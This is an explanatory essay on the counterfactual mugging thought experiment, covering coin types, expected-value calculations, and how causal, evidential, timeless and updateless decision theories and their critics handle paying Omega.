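# Counterfactual Mugging with Ordinary, Quantum and Logical Coins

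## The offer, the three kinds of coin and the arithmetic

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how someone with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. Omega, a being that reliably predicts what people do, has tossed a coin, and you have lost. It asks you for a small sum. If you had won, it would have given you a large sum, but only if you are the sort of person who pays after losing. Paying now gains you nothing because the toss is over, but if you had heard of the arrangement before the toss, you would have wanted to be someone who pays. People who have worked on the problem disagree about which of these two facts should settle the choice, and about whether the kind of coin matters.

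The problem in its usual form dates from 19 March 2009, when Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and choice. He may not have been the first to think of it, since a commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar idea of Korff's in 2007.

### What Omega offers

Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it is therefore asking you for $100. It says that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega is perfectly honest, and you know it. It can work out what you would do if it asked, even when it never asks. Tails is the asking outcome and heads is the reward outcome.

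You first hear of the game when you learn that you have lost the toss, so nothing binds you except your own way of deciding. With notice, as Nesov observes, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refused Omega its $100. Paying would then have been cheaper than refusing, and you would have paid. Your decision now will affect nothing else in the world, and you will never meet Omega again.

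Several of the post's first readers wondered why a being that can predict people would bother to toss coins, and suspected a swindle. To rule this out, the problem requires that Omega's decision to play not depend on how the coin falls. If Omega played only when it already knew that the result would cost you money, the odds would never have been even. A reply beneath Nesov's follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), makes this explicit by stating that Omega is not trying to win anything.

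### What a payer gains and loses

Before the toss, the two outcomes are equally likely. A payer gets $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, so being a payer is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Someone who refuses to pay gives nothing on tails and gets nothing on heads, so their expected value is $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

The same formula applies before the toss and after seeing tails. If h is the probability of heads, being a payer is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars more than being a refuser. This gives $4,950 when h is one half and −$100 when h is zero. Paying and refusing are worth the same when h is 1/101, a little under one per cent. People agree on this algebra but disagree about which h a person should use after seeing tails.

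The figure of one half belongs to the agent's prior, the probabilities the agent assigns before learning the outcome. Replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what one has observed is called updating. The standard rule for updating, conditionalisation, sets the new probability of a claim to the old probability of the claim together with the evidence, divided by the old probability of the evidence. Heads together with a request for money had a prior probability of zero, and the request had a prior probability of one half, so once Omega asks, the probability of heads is 0 ÷ 0.5, or zero. Fusco (2024), in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, describes it as Bayesian lore that rationality requires us to update in this way. Someone who pays Omega can accept this rule for belief and be certain that the coin landed tails, but still hold that the choice should be based on the prior probability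 of one half.

The possible gain is a hundred times the possible loss so that nearly everybody would find the bet attractive before the toss. Money is worth less to most people the more of it they have, so no cautious person would want an even bet of $100 against $100.

### How good a predictor Omega has to be

Omega need not be infallible. Suppose that it predicts correctly with probability q, and that it errs equally often about payers and refusers. On heads a payer now gets the $10,000 only when Omega reads them correctly, so being a payer is worth 0.5 × (10,000q − 100). A refuser gets the $10,000 when Omega makes a mistake, which is worth 0.5 × 10,000(1 − q). The payer's advantage is the difference:

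0.5 × [(2q − 1) × 10,000 − 100].

This is positive once 2q − 1 exceeds 0.01, that is, once q exceeds 0.505.

| Omega's accuracy (q) | Worth of being a payer | Worth of being a refuser | Payer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 | −$50 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $2,950 | $2,000 | $950 |
| 0.9 | $4,450 | $500 | $3,950 |
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |

If Omega guesses at random, people who would pay and people who would refuse have the same expected reward, so paying loses $50 on average. Paying has the higher expected value once Omega predicts even slightly better than chance.

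The same threshold appears in Newcomb's problem, the older puzzle from which this one descends. In that puzzle, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a smaller sum in an open one. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* worked out that if the large sum is a hundred times the small one, people who take only the closed box do better on average when the predictor's accuracy, q, is above 50.5%. The thresholds match because in both puzzles (2q − 1) times the large sum has to exceed the small one. Another commenter objected that people who decide by tossing their own coin defeat any such predictor. That seems right, so the calculation applies only to people whom Omega can predict better than chance.

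A third commenter arrived at a much lower threshold, one per cent, by supposing that you are unsure whether Omega is both accurate and honest, and that nobody gets a reward if it is not. A commitment to pay then has an expected cost of $50 and an expected reward of $5,000 multiplied by your confidence in Omega, so you break even at one per cent confidence. The threshold is lower because refusers never get the reward by mistake, as they sometimes would from an Omega that was honest but inaccurate. Neither threshold gives a reason to pay to someone who has seen tails and updated, because paying then costs $100 however accurate Omega is.

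### Policies, and two theories of choice

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions, covering every observation the agent might make. Only two policies matter in Nesov's problem, "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked", because on heads Omega asks for nothing and you have nothing to decide. The $4,950 is the expected value of the policy "pay if asked", while the −$100 is the value of the act of paying once the coin has landed tails.

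The gap between the two can arise without an all-seeing stranger. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game they regard as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob, who understands very well how she thinks. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own losses are set so that he does best by stating his true belief. Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing, and if she hides it, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents. But if she is someone who always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one. She therefore loses an average of 50 cents a game if she shows low cards and 25 cents if she always hides her card. Alice holding a low card is in the same position as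 someone Omega asks for $100.

A decision theory is meant to identify the best option, given what the agent believes and wants. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga describes the main rival theories as different ways of supposing that one performs an act. To apply any of them, one adjusts the agent's probabilities to fit the supposition, then ranks acts by how well things can be expected to go under the adjusted probabilities.

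Evidential decision theory (EDT) makes the adjustment by conditionalising on the act. You should choose the act that would give you the best expectation of how things are if you learned you had chosen it. On causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, explains that EDT considers an option's evidential connections to possible outcomes, while CDT considers the agent's beliefs about its causal connections to them. The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that it is full, so EDT favours that, but nothing you do now can fill or empty the box, so CDT favours taking both.

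According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Counterfactual Mugging* (2023), causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay. Paying has no good effects, and since you already know that the coin landed tails, it is not evidence of any reward either. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because it chooses the policy that is best by the prior.

### Three kinds of coin

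So far the coin has been just a source of even odds. It could be any of three quite different things.

A deterministic coin is one that lands the same way in nearly all quantum branches. A quantum coin is a random device whose outcomes all occur, in different branches, according to the many-worlds view. A logical coin replaces the toss with a mathematical fact that the agent does not know, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even.

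The many-worlds view is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that originated with the physicist Hugh Everett. Quantum theory describes a particle about to be measured as a combination of several possible results, but an observer sees only one. On some interpretations measurement destroys the rest of the combination, whereas on Everett's every result occurs, each in a separate branch of reality that has practically no further contact with the others. Observers are part of the physical world, so they branch too. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, describes the person who exists now as instantly becoming a multitude. Each branch has a weight that serves as its probability. Physicists disagree about whether the many-worlds view is true. If it is, and Omega's coin was a quantum coin, then another branch contains a person with your name and memories whom Omega did not ask for money, and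 who has $10,000 if you are a payer.

Nesov wanted to rule out that thought. In a postscript he stipulates a deterministic coin, one that gives the same result in almost all of the many worlds, weighted by measure, and he tells the reader not to care about the rest. When a reader asked about this, Nesov replied that the clause "stops the excuse" of other real versions of you who receive the money. People did use that excuse, including one commenter who listed the conditions under which he would pay, a quantum coin among them, and concluded that with all of them ruled out he probably would not.

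The postscript also rules out a second meeting with Omega, a point Nesov added after another reader's answer had depended on it. If the game repeats, a reputation for paying earns money in later rounds, so even a selfish updater has a reason to hand over the $100. With both stipulations, the reward exists in no future and in almost no other branch, so the only remaining argument for paying is a calculation about something that did not happen.

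Some readers thought that Nesov had contradicted himself, because a coin that lands tails in practically every branch cannot be fair. One reply gave the example of the 1,098,374,928th digit of pi. Neither player knows whether it is odd, and both could find out, but if they agree not to look, they can bet on it at even odds although the answer is the same in every branch. For the arithmetic, then, fairness depends on what the players know. This answers the objection, and it makes the $4,950 the same for all three coins. The coins differ in whether heads happens in other branches or could have happened. A quantum coin that lands tails here lands heads in other branches. A deterministic coin lands heads in almost none, though it would have with a different flick of the thumb, and a logical coin could not have landed heads at all.

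### Committing, being and paying

Some of the early discussion went in circles because people were answering different questions.

One question is what to commit to before the toss, if you get the chance. According to LessWrong's entry, people generally agree that anyone who can commit in advance should do so. This includes followers of CDT, since a contract signed beforehand is a cause of what Omega later predicts. The contract has an expected value of $4,950.

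The wider question of what kind of agent to be arises even for people who will never get notice of this particular game. A commenter on Nesov's post reasoned that if x is your chance of ever being in the game, resolving today to pay is worth $4,950 times x, which is tiny but positive. For people who design agents, the question is a practical one. Soares and Fallenstein, who work through a case of blackmail, argue that a designer should prefer an agent that carries out the best mapping from observations to actions, even if some single action in that mapping looks bad on its own.

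Another commenter accepted the figure of $4,950 times x but thought that a person who had never considered the matter until Omega appeared should subtract $100 from it. By that calculation, becoming a payer on the spot is profitable only if the chance of another such game is above about two per cent, and Nesov sets that chance at zero in his postscript.

Payers do better on average than refusers, but that may not settle whether paying is the right choice. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of the opportunities you have from doing well because of the decisions you make. In counterfactual mugging, the payers' whole advantage comes on heads, when they decide nothing and receive money because they would have paid on tails. Agents make a choice only on tails, where refusers end up $100 richer than payers.

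Getting from the commitment to the act requires a principle that connects them. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, calls one candidate dynamic consistency: a plan is rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out. This principle can fail even for someone who updates by conditionalisation and knows that they will choose rationally at each step. Nearly everyone would choose in advance to pay Omega, but for an updater who follows CDT or EDT, it is not rational to carry out that plan. Such a person can be willing to sign the contract on Monday and yet, if no contract was signed and the coin landed tails, keep the $100 on Tuesday, having changed their mind only about how the coin fell.

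## The case for updating and keeping the money

You can keep the $100 and still agree that being a payer was worth $4,950 before the toss. But you now know that the coin landed tails, and Omega gives no money on tails. Paying would leave you $100 poorer and change nothing else.

On this view, the prior probability of one half measured your ignorance about the toss, and it stopped being useful once you saw the result. People assign probabilities to keep track of what they know. If you go back to one half after seeing tails, you choose as if you had not learned the fact that determines whether paying can do any good.

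This can persuade even people who take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a friend who wants you to be rich can see into that box. Whatever the friend sees, they will advise you to take both boxes. A one-boxer can reply that people have to act on their own evidence, which does not include the contents of the box. That reply doesn't work when Omega asks for $100, because you already know everything the friend could tell you.

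### Guaranteed Payoffs

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the thought into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When you are certain which state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings the most. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle, since we need a theory of expected utility only when something is uncertain.

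In counterfactual mugging, the state is tails, so paying loses you $100 and refusing loses you nothing. The principle therefore requires you to refuse. This argument assumes neither causal nor evidential decision theory.

A Bayesian might object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they learn from experience. MacAskill answers that your evidence has probability one for you, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. Near-certainty is enough in counterfactual mugging, because refusing has the higher expected value for anyone who is more than about 99% sure of tails.

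MacAskill argues against functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. According to FDT, you should act as though you were choosing the output of your algorithm everywhere it runs. In MacAskill's case Bomb, you must take one of two boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box, and she left a note telling you so. FDT still recommends the left box, because if your algorithm chose left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb.

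A policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in 10²⁴ cases. By the probabilities that held before the prediction, it therefore has the higher expected value for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶, provided that the predictor was working out what you would do on seeing a bomb. Paying Omega is a much smaller loss than burning to death, but the argument for it has the same form. How much Bomb should worry someone who would pay Omega depends on how far we can trust our intuitions about an event so rare that practically nobody with the left-box policy would ever face it.

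In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski replied that a decision problem should clearly specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they handle every situation that process can produce. Here, those situations include both heads and tails, which are equally likely. MacAskill had already seen a version of this reply and thought it proved too much. Suppose you used to believe you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found you prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice according to your prior, yet you should obviously eat the hummus.

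Demski's answer to the sandwich example seems right. The prior ranks policies, and the best policy by anybody's prior is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Updating leads to the same lunch as choosing by the prior, because what you gain from hummus if you like hummus does not depend on what you would have eaten if you had liked avocado. In counterfactual mugging, however, the gain on heads does depend on what you would do on tails. An updater accepts this but denies that it gives someone who knows the coin landed tails a reason to pay. MacAskill says that he does not find it compelling to assess people by how they do in possible worlds they are not in.

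Schwarz makes the same complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you, and that you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1 once, with no prospect of ever being in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer would probably have left alone the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz calls such recommendations insane. He says that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. The updater pays in Schwarz's case and keeps the money in Omega's, but in both cases disregards an outcome that is no longer available.

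Schwarz concedes that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept. Even so, many philosophers seem to share his reaction. A post from June 2026, also titled *Functional Decision Theory*, reports that virtually all the analytic philosophers who sympathise with the LessWrong community think its members often make mistakes about decision theory. This is one person's impression of what philosophers think, and it doesn't show who is right.

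### Why CDT and EDT both refuse

Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the agent should keep the money when Omega asks for it, but for different reasons. The difference becomes clear when the problem is changed slightly.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes the causal calculation using a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, you cut the arrows that lead into it, set it to the option you are considering, and work out what changes downstream. Neither the coin nor Omega's prediction is downstream of the act, so both stay the same whichever option you set. If the coin landed tails, paying yields −$100 and refusing yields $0.

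The evidential calculation conditions on the act without changing the graph. A prediction that you would pay earns you money only on heads, and the probability of heads is zero whether or not you pay. So although paying would normally be excellent evidence that Omega predicted you would pay, the expected values are again −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing.

Now suppose that Omega made its prediction yesterday and has tossed the coin but is covering it with its hand. You must say now whether you will pay if the coin shows tails, and your answer binds you. Let r be the probability that Omega predicted you would pay. On CDT, r is the same whatever you say, so agreeing is worth

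0.5 × 10,000r − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000r − 50,

and declining is worth 5,000r. Declining is better by $50 for every value of r. On EDT, your answer is evidence about the prediction. Given that you agree, r is one and you can expect $4,950, and given that you decline, r is zero and you can expect nothing.

| Value of paying minus value of refusing | Coin still covered, prediction already made | Tails in view |
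|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$50 | −$100 |
| EDT | $4,950 | −$100 |

A follower of EDT therefore refuses only because they have seen the coin, whereas a follower of CDT refuses whether or not they have seen it, as long as Omega has already made its prediction. If Omega had not yet made it, CDT would favour agreeing to pay, just as it favours signing a contract before the toss.

EDT can recommend paying a predictor when the payment would be evidence about something still unknown. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an automated investor that stands to lose $150 million if a scandal, which has a 0.4% probability, breaks at a certain company. An honest and perfectly accurate researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. She then asks the investor for $100 million only if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse.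 Once she asks, paying proves that there is no scandal and refusing proves that there is one, so EDT recommends paying $100 million to avoid learning of a $150 million loss. CDT recommends refusing, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. When Omega asks for money, you already know how the coin landed, so paying gives you no new evidence about it and EDT does not recommend paying.

### Timeless decision theory in 2009

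Rejecting CDT is not enough to make someone pay. The best example is timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's. TDT extends CDT's causal graphs to represent correlated computations, one of which is the agent (Yudkowsky 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*). It recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky had sketched how it works a year earlier in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you can conclude that the one on Venus does too, even though no signal has passed between them and you already knew exactly how both were set up. Yudkowsky accounts for this by adding a point to the graph for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow from it to each display. Your decision is also the result of a computation,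 and an accurate predictor's forecast depends on that result as much as your own behaviour does. When you use TDT to evaluate an option, you change the result itself, so the forecast changes too.

The value of an act A is then the sum, over all outcomes O, of

utility of O × P(O would follow if this computation yielded A, given the rest of the universe).

The final clause causes the trouble in counterfactual mugging, because the rest of the universe includes a coin that you have seen land tails. If the result of your computation changes to "pay", Omega's forecast changes to "would pay", but that forecast earns you nothing on tails. Paying therefore yields −$100 and refusing yields $0, just as on CDT. TDT removes one obstacle to paying, the idea that your choice has no bearing on what Omega predicted, but it still has you update on the coin.

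Yudkowsky was not happy with this. In 2009 he thought that paying was right because people who expected offers like Omega's would want to become people who pay. But he had no general theory that recommended paying. He could say informally that you should choose as if you did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no formal rule for making a choice in one state of knowledge depend on probabilities from another. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he says that TDT still has open problems, one of which Nesov and Wei Dai may have solved with updateless decision theory.

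### A disposition worth having and an act worth doing

Refusers still have to respond to the fact that payers do better on average. MacAskill answers that we can evaluate characters, rules and dispositions as well as acts, and that the best disposition may lead to an act that is not the best. He suggests judging everything by the same standard, which is whether it maximises expected utility. If we measure expected utility as CDT does, it can be right to be someone who would pay Omega but wrong to pay. MacAskill sees no contradiction in calling the disposition rational and the act irrational, because they are different things.

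A profitable disposition also doesn't prove much about which acts are rational, because the profit depends on what other people happen to reward. MacAskill observes that in a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow some other theory. Schwarz likewise says that which theory does better depends on how we measure success. Followers of CDT do better than others who face the same choice, but followers of FDT may do better if we also count which choices people get to face. He accepts that the second comparison would interest an engineer who wanted to build an agent that scored well over its lifetime. But the engineer could also achieve this by changing what the agent wants. A follower of CDT who is proud enough to ruin a blackmailer, even at a loss to themselves, will rarely be blackmailed. Similarly, a follower of CDT who would feel more than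 $100 worth of shame at refusing Omega would pay, and Omega would know it.

Updaters can also explain why acting like a committed person works in Newcomb's problem and fails here. If you take only the closed box without having committed beforehand, you learn that you were a one-boxer all along and that the box is full. Keeping the $100 Omega asks for likewise shows that you were never a payer, but you would want to learn that when the coin has landed tails.

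The difficulty with this distinction is that people who really had the profitable disposition would hand over the money now, so anyone who refuses did not have it. They then have to say that it was best to be a payer and that they are glad they weren't one. These judgements are consistent, since the first is about the average over both outcomes and the second is only about the case where the coin lands tails. But they conflict as guides to action.

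Both sides think that it is better to be a payer and that paying on tails loses $100. One side calls the payment rational, and the other calls it an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. If there is no deeper fact about what rationality requires, they may disagree only about the word "rational". This diagnosis is convincing when we judge somebody else's payment. It is less help to a person whom Omega has just asked for $100, who must still decide whether to pay even if everyone agrees on what the word means.

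### If the person asked might be a simulation

An updater who cares only about the effects of their acts may still have a reason to pay. Omega has to find out somehow what you would do on tails. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega finds out by running a detailed simulation in which you hear that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100. The simulated person sees and hears exactly what the real person would on tails, so if you face Omega's request, you could be either of them.

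The coin is fair and each outcome produces one person who hears the request, so you should think it equally likely that you are the real person on tails and the simulated one on heads. If you are real, paying costs $100. If you are simulated, paying causes Omega to give the original $10,000. The expected effect of paying is therefore

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

This is the same figure as before the toss, but it now comes from updated beliefs and CDT. Guaranteed Payoffs no longer applies, because you are no longer certain which state the world is in. Paying is better whenever the probability that you are the simulation is above 1/101, so you do not need to think the two possibilities are equally likely.

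The argument assumes, among other things, that Omega's simulation is conscious, or at least the sort of thing you could turn out to be. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not run anything like your thought processes. If the Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor could do better than chance just by knowing where you came from. An Omega that worked this way would give you no reason to think you might exist only in its calculations.

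We also have to suppose that Omega is honest only outside the simulation. Inside it, you are told that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. If Omega were honest there too, you could infer from hearing "tails" that you were real, and keep the money.

Finally, the simulated person has to care how much money the original gets. The simulated person will get none of the $10,000 and may cease to exist as soon as they have answered. If someone with even odds of being simulated cares only about themselves, paying gains them nothing in the simulation and costs $100 outside it, for an expected loss of $50. But they need to care only a little about the original. At the same odds, paying is worthwhile if they value a dollar for the original at more than one cent for themselves.

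The odds are harder to settle if Omega runs its simulation before tossing the coin. Omega's request then goes to one simulated person if the coin lands heads, and to one simulated and one real person if it lands tails. On a view called thirding, you should give each of the three the same probability. On the rival view, halfing, heads keeps its probability of one half and the two people on tails split the rest equally. With Omega's usual sums you should pay on either view, since paying is worth $3,300 by thirding and $4,975 by halfing. But suppose Omega asked for $150 and offered only $100. Before the toss, this is a bad bet, with an expected loss of $25. When you get the request, paying has an expected loss of about $17 by thirding, so you would refuse, but an expected gain of $12.50 by halfing, so you would pay.

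In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how far beliefs of this kind can bring CDT into line with the policy that is best in advance. They suggest that perhaps you should treat anything certain to act exactly as you do as a copy of you, so they don't require predictors to literally run simulations. They use a generalised form of thirding, in which the probability of being at a given decision point is proportional to how often you should expect that point to occur. In their sense, CDT accepts a policy if someone who expects to follow it could not do better by acting differently just this once.

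Their central theorem covers problems in which every prediction or other response to you works as though it depended on a finite number of independent samples of your behaviour. They prove that in these problems, the policies that are best in advance are among those that CDT accepts. A response can be modelled this way exactly when its probabilities can be written as polynomials with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of your acts.

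Counterfactual mugging fits the description because a perfect prediction amounts to a single sample. If you pay with probability p, the expected value of your policy in advance is 4,950p dollars, and CDT accepts only the policy of paying with certainty. We can model an Omega with accuracy q as simulating you with probability 2q − 1 and otherwise guessing at random. Paying is then the better act if the accuracy is above 50.5%, the same threshold as before.

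Cooper and colleagues extend the result beyond polynomials. If the responses are continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate the problem ever more closely. If they are also differentiable, a further generalisation of thirding applies directly. The approach fails when a response can jump, as it would if Omega rewarded only people who were at least 90% likely to pay. For some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about where you are will always reconcile CDT with the best policy.

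Even where the theorem holds, it does not guarantee that a follower of CDT will choose the best policy, since CDT may also accept others. Cooper and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between twins in which one twin decides twice and forgets the first decision before making the second. For the other twin, CDT with these beliefs accepts cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy as judged in advance. It also accepts never cooperating, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy.

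## The case for choosing by the prior and paying

In the simulation argument, an updater pays because they are unsure how the coin landed. Supporters of updateless choice think you should pay even if you are certain that you are real and that the coin landed tails. They accept that you will lose the $100 and get no reward. They think you should rank policies, and that seeing the coin tells you which part of the best policy to carry out without giving you a reason to rank them again.

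### Scoring policies

To choose updatelessly, you list the possible policies, score each one by the prior, and then do whatever the winner prescribes for the observation you have made. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

Here E is a complete way things could go, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent does this calculation before observing anything and keeps the policy with the highest score. When an observation arrives, the agent looks up what that policy prescribes. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers its best policy never has to calculate another expected utility.

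In Nesov's problem, the policy "pay if asked" has an expected value of $4,950, and "refuse if asked" has an expected value of $0. When Omega asks, the agent follows the first policy and hands over $100. The agent is certain that the coin landed tails and needs that belief to identify what its policy prescribes, but it does not revise the probability of one half used to calculate the expected values. It therefore knowingly breaks MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs.

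Wei Dai proposed this way of choosing in August 2009, five months after Nesov's post. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input X and must return an output. S considers what would follow if it returned Y rather than Z on input X. If it returned Y, any program running S on X would receive Y, and so would any program running a different algorithm that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical universe as such a program, with S running inside it. S has a probability distribution over the programs that might be its universe, and it chooses the output with the best expected result across them.

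Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program. The agent starts with $100. On the asking outcome, it loses the $100 if S responds to the request by paying. On the reward outcome, it gains $10,000 if Omega's prediction routine, applied to S and the same request, returns "pay". An agent that pays ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses always ends up with $100, so paying is better by the familiar $4,950 on average. To calculate this, the agent must judge how its own output relates to the output of Omega's routine. Dai leaves this judgment to a "mathematical intuition", which he does not specify because nobody knew how to reason well about uncertain mathematical facts.

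Dai's algorithm never updates explicitly. It can ignore any program that never runs it on X and does not depend on its answer, so it does not need to set that program's probability to zero. In counterfactual mugging, the agent cannot ignore the reward outcome, because even though it hears no request there, Omega's prediction depends on how it would answer one.

The 2009 version had the agent choose one output at a time, and Dai found a fault in it the following year. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain the fault with a game in which you press a red or a green button, lose your memory of the press, and then choose again, knowing that this is the second time. You get $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to press green both times, but you may not follow it if you choose each press separately. If you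 think your other self will press green with probability g, green is worth 10g and red is worth 5(1 − g), so you press red when g is below one third. Two selves who each expect the other to press red will both press red and get $5. An agent following Dai's revised theory scores whole policies, as McAllister's formula does, and so presses green twice. Agents following either version pay Omega, because counterfactual mugging involves only one decision.

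### Why updating usually does no harm

Even if planning in advance is the right way to choose, updating works well in ordinary life because the two methods nearly always lead to the same acts. The exceptions have a common structure, which a short derivation shows.

Let s stand for a possible state of the world, P(s) for its prior probability, and u(s, π) for the utility that an agent with policy π gets in that state. The value of the policy is

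V(π) = Σ P(s) × u(s, π).

Suppose that the payoff in each state depends only on what the agent does there, that is, on the act π(o) that the policy prescribes for the observation o which the agent makes in that state. We can then group the states by observation:

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × [Σ P(s | o) × u(s, π(o))],

where the inner sum covers the states in which the agent observes o. The expression in brackets is the expected utility of the act π(o) for someone who has updated on o. Each act appears in only one bracket, so you can choose the best act for each observation without thinking about the others. Multiplying a bracket by P(o) does not change which act is best in it. An agent that updates and then maximises will therefore carry out the best policy, even if it has never thought about policies.

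Dai gives an example in which an agent that never updates behaves exactly like one that does. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent announces a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores the announcement after the draw. The score doesn't depend on what the agent would have announced after a different sequence of draws. The best policy is always to announce the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is the same probability that conditionalisation gives. This is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two.

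Omega breaks the condition. An agent who gets the reward has heard no request, yet the size of their payoff depends on what their policy prescribes for a request. If x is 1 for a payer and 0 for a refuser, the value of the policy is

V = 0.5 × (−100x) + 0.5 × (10,000x).

The same x appears in both terms, but an updater who has seen tails maximises the first term and leaves out the second, which is a hundred times as large.

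The derivation also assumes that the probabilities of the states do not depend on the policy, and blackmail can break that assumption. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher who has read the source code of an automated investor. She has built a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the investor sends her $100 million within a day. She will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the investor will pay. Once she has released it, an investor that follows CDT pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. But an investor whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus and loses nothing, so the probability of facing the virus depends on the policy.

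According to Demski and colleagues, an updateless agent will act as though it had updated on an observation if its choice has a negligible effect both on how well things go after other observations and on how probable each observation is. The better-known cases for updating, such as medical tests, weather forecasts and tasting sandwiches, meet both conditions. If our intuition that we should always update comes from such cases, it is weak evidence about what to do when Omega asks for money. People may hold the intuition for other reasons, so this does not refute it, but it explains how the intuition could be reliable in daily life and wrong here.

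The same analysis addresses the worry that an updateless agent ignores what it knows. Demski and colleagues consider an Omega whose coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega shows you several demonstration flips before the one that counts. On that flip, it asks you for $10 if the coin lands on the asking side, and gives you $100 if it lands on the reward side and you would have paid. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing these particular demonstration flips, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay only if the probability of the asking side is below 10/11. If all n demonstration flips land on the asking side, the probability that the next one does too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so you should pay after eight, be indifferent after nine, and refuse after ten.

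In another version, Omega rewards you according to your total probability of paying across all the demonstrations you might have seen. Paying after any one run of flips then raises your chance of the reward after every run, so the best policy is to pay whatever you saw. An updateless agent therefore uses the demonstration flips only when Omega's prediction depends on them. In both versions, it does not treat losing the final flip as a reason not to pay, because the reward depends on what it would do after that loss.

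### The card game without an all-seeing predictor

The card game from *Embedded Agency* shows the same failure of the condition in a setting where nobody offers money for good character. Alice can show or hide her card, and she loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob gives that it is high. Bob answers honestly because he loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he really thinks that the card is high with probability b, his expected loss is

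(1 − b)p² + b(1 − p)²,

which is smallest when p equals b.

Alice has four policies, if we leave out the ones that involve chance. The losses below assume that Bob knows which policy she follows.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide every card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show low cards, hide high ones | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide low cards, show high ones | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
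| Show every card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Three of the policies cost the same because each tells Bob exactly which card Alice has. Whatever her policy, Bob's probability p that the card is high averages one half over the two cards, since half the cards are high and he interprets her behaviour correctly. The average of p² is therefore one quarter plus the variance of p. Any information that reaches Bob increases the variance, so Alice does best to tell him nothing.

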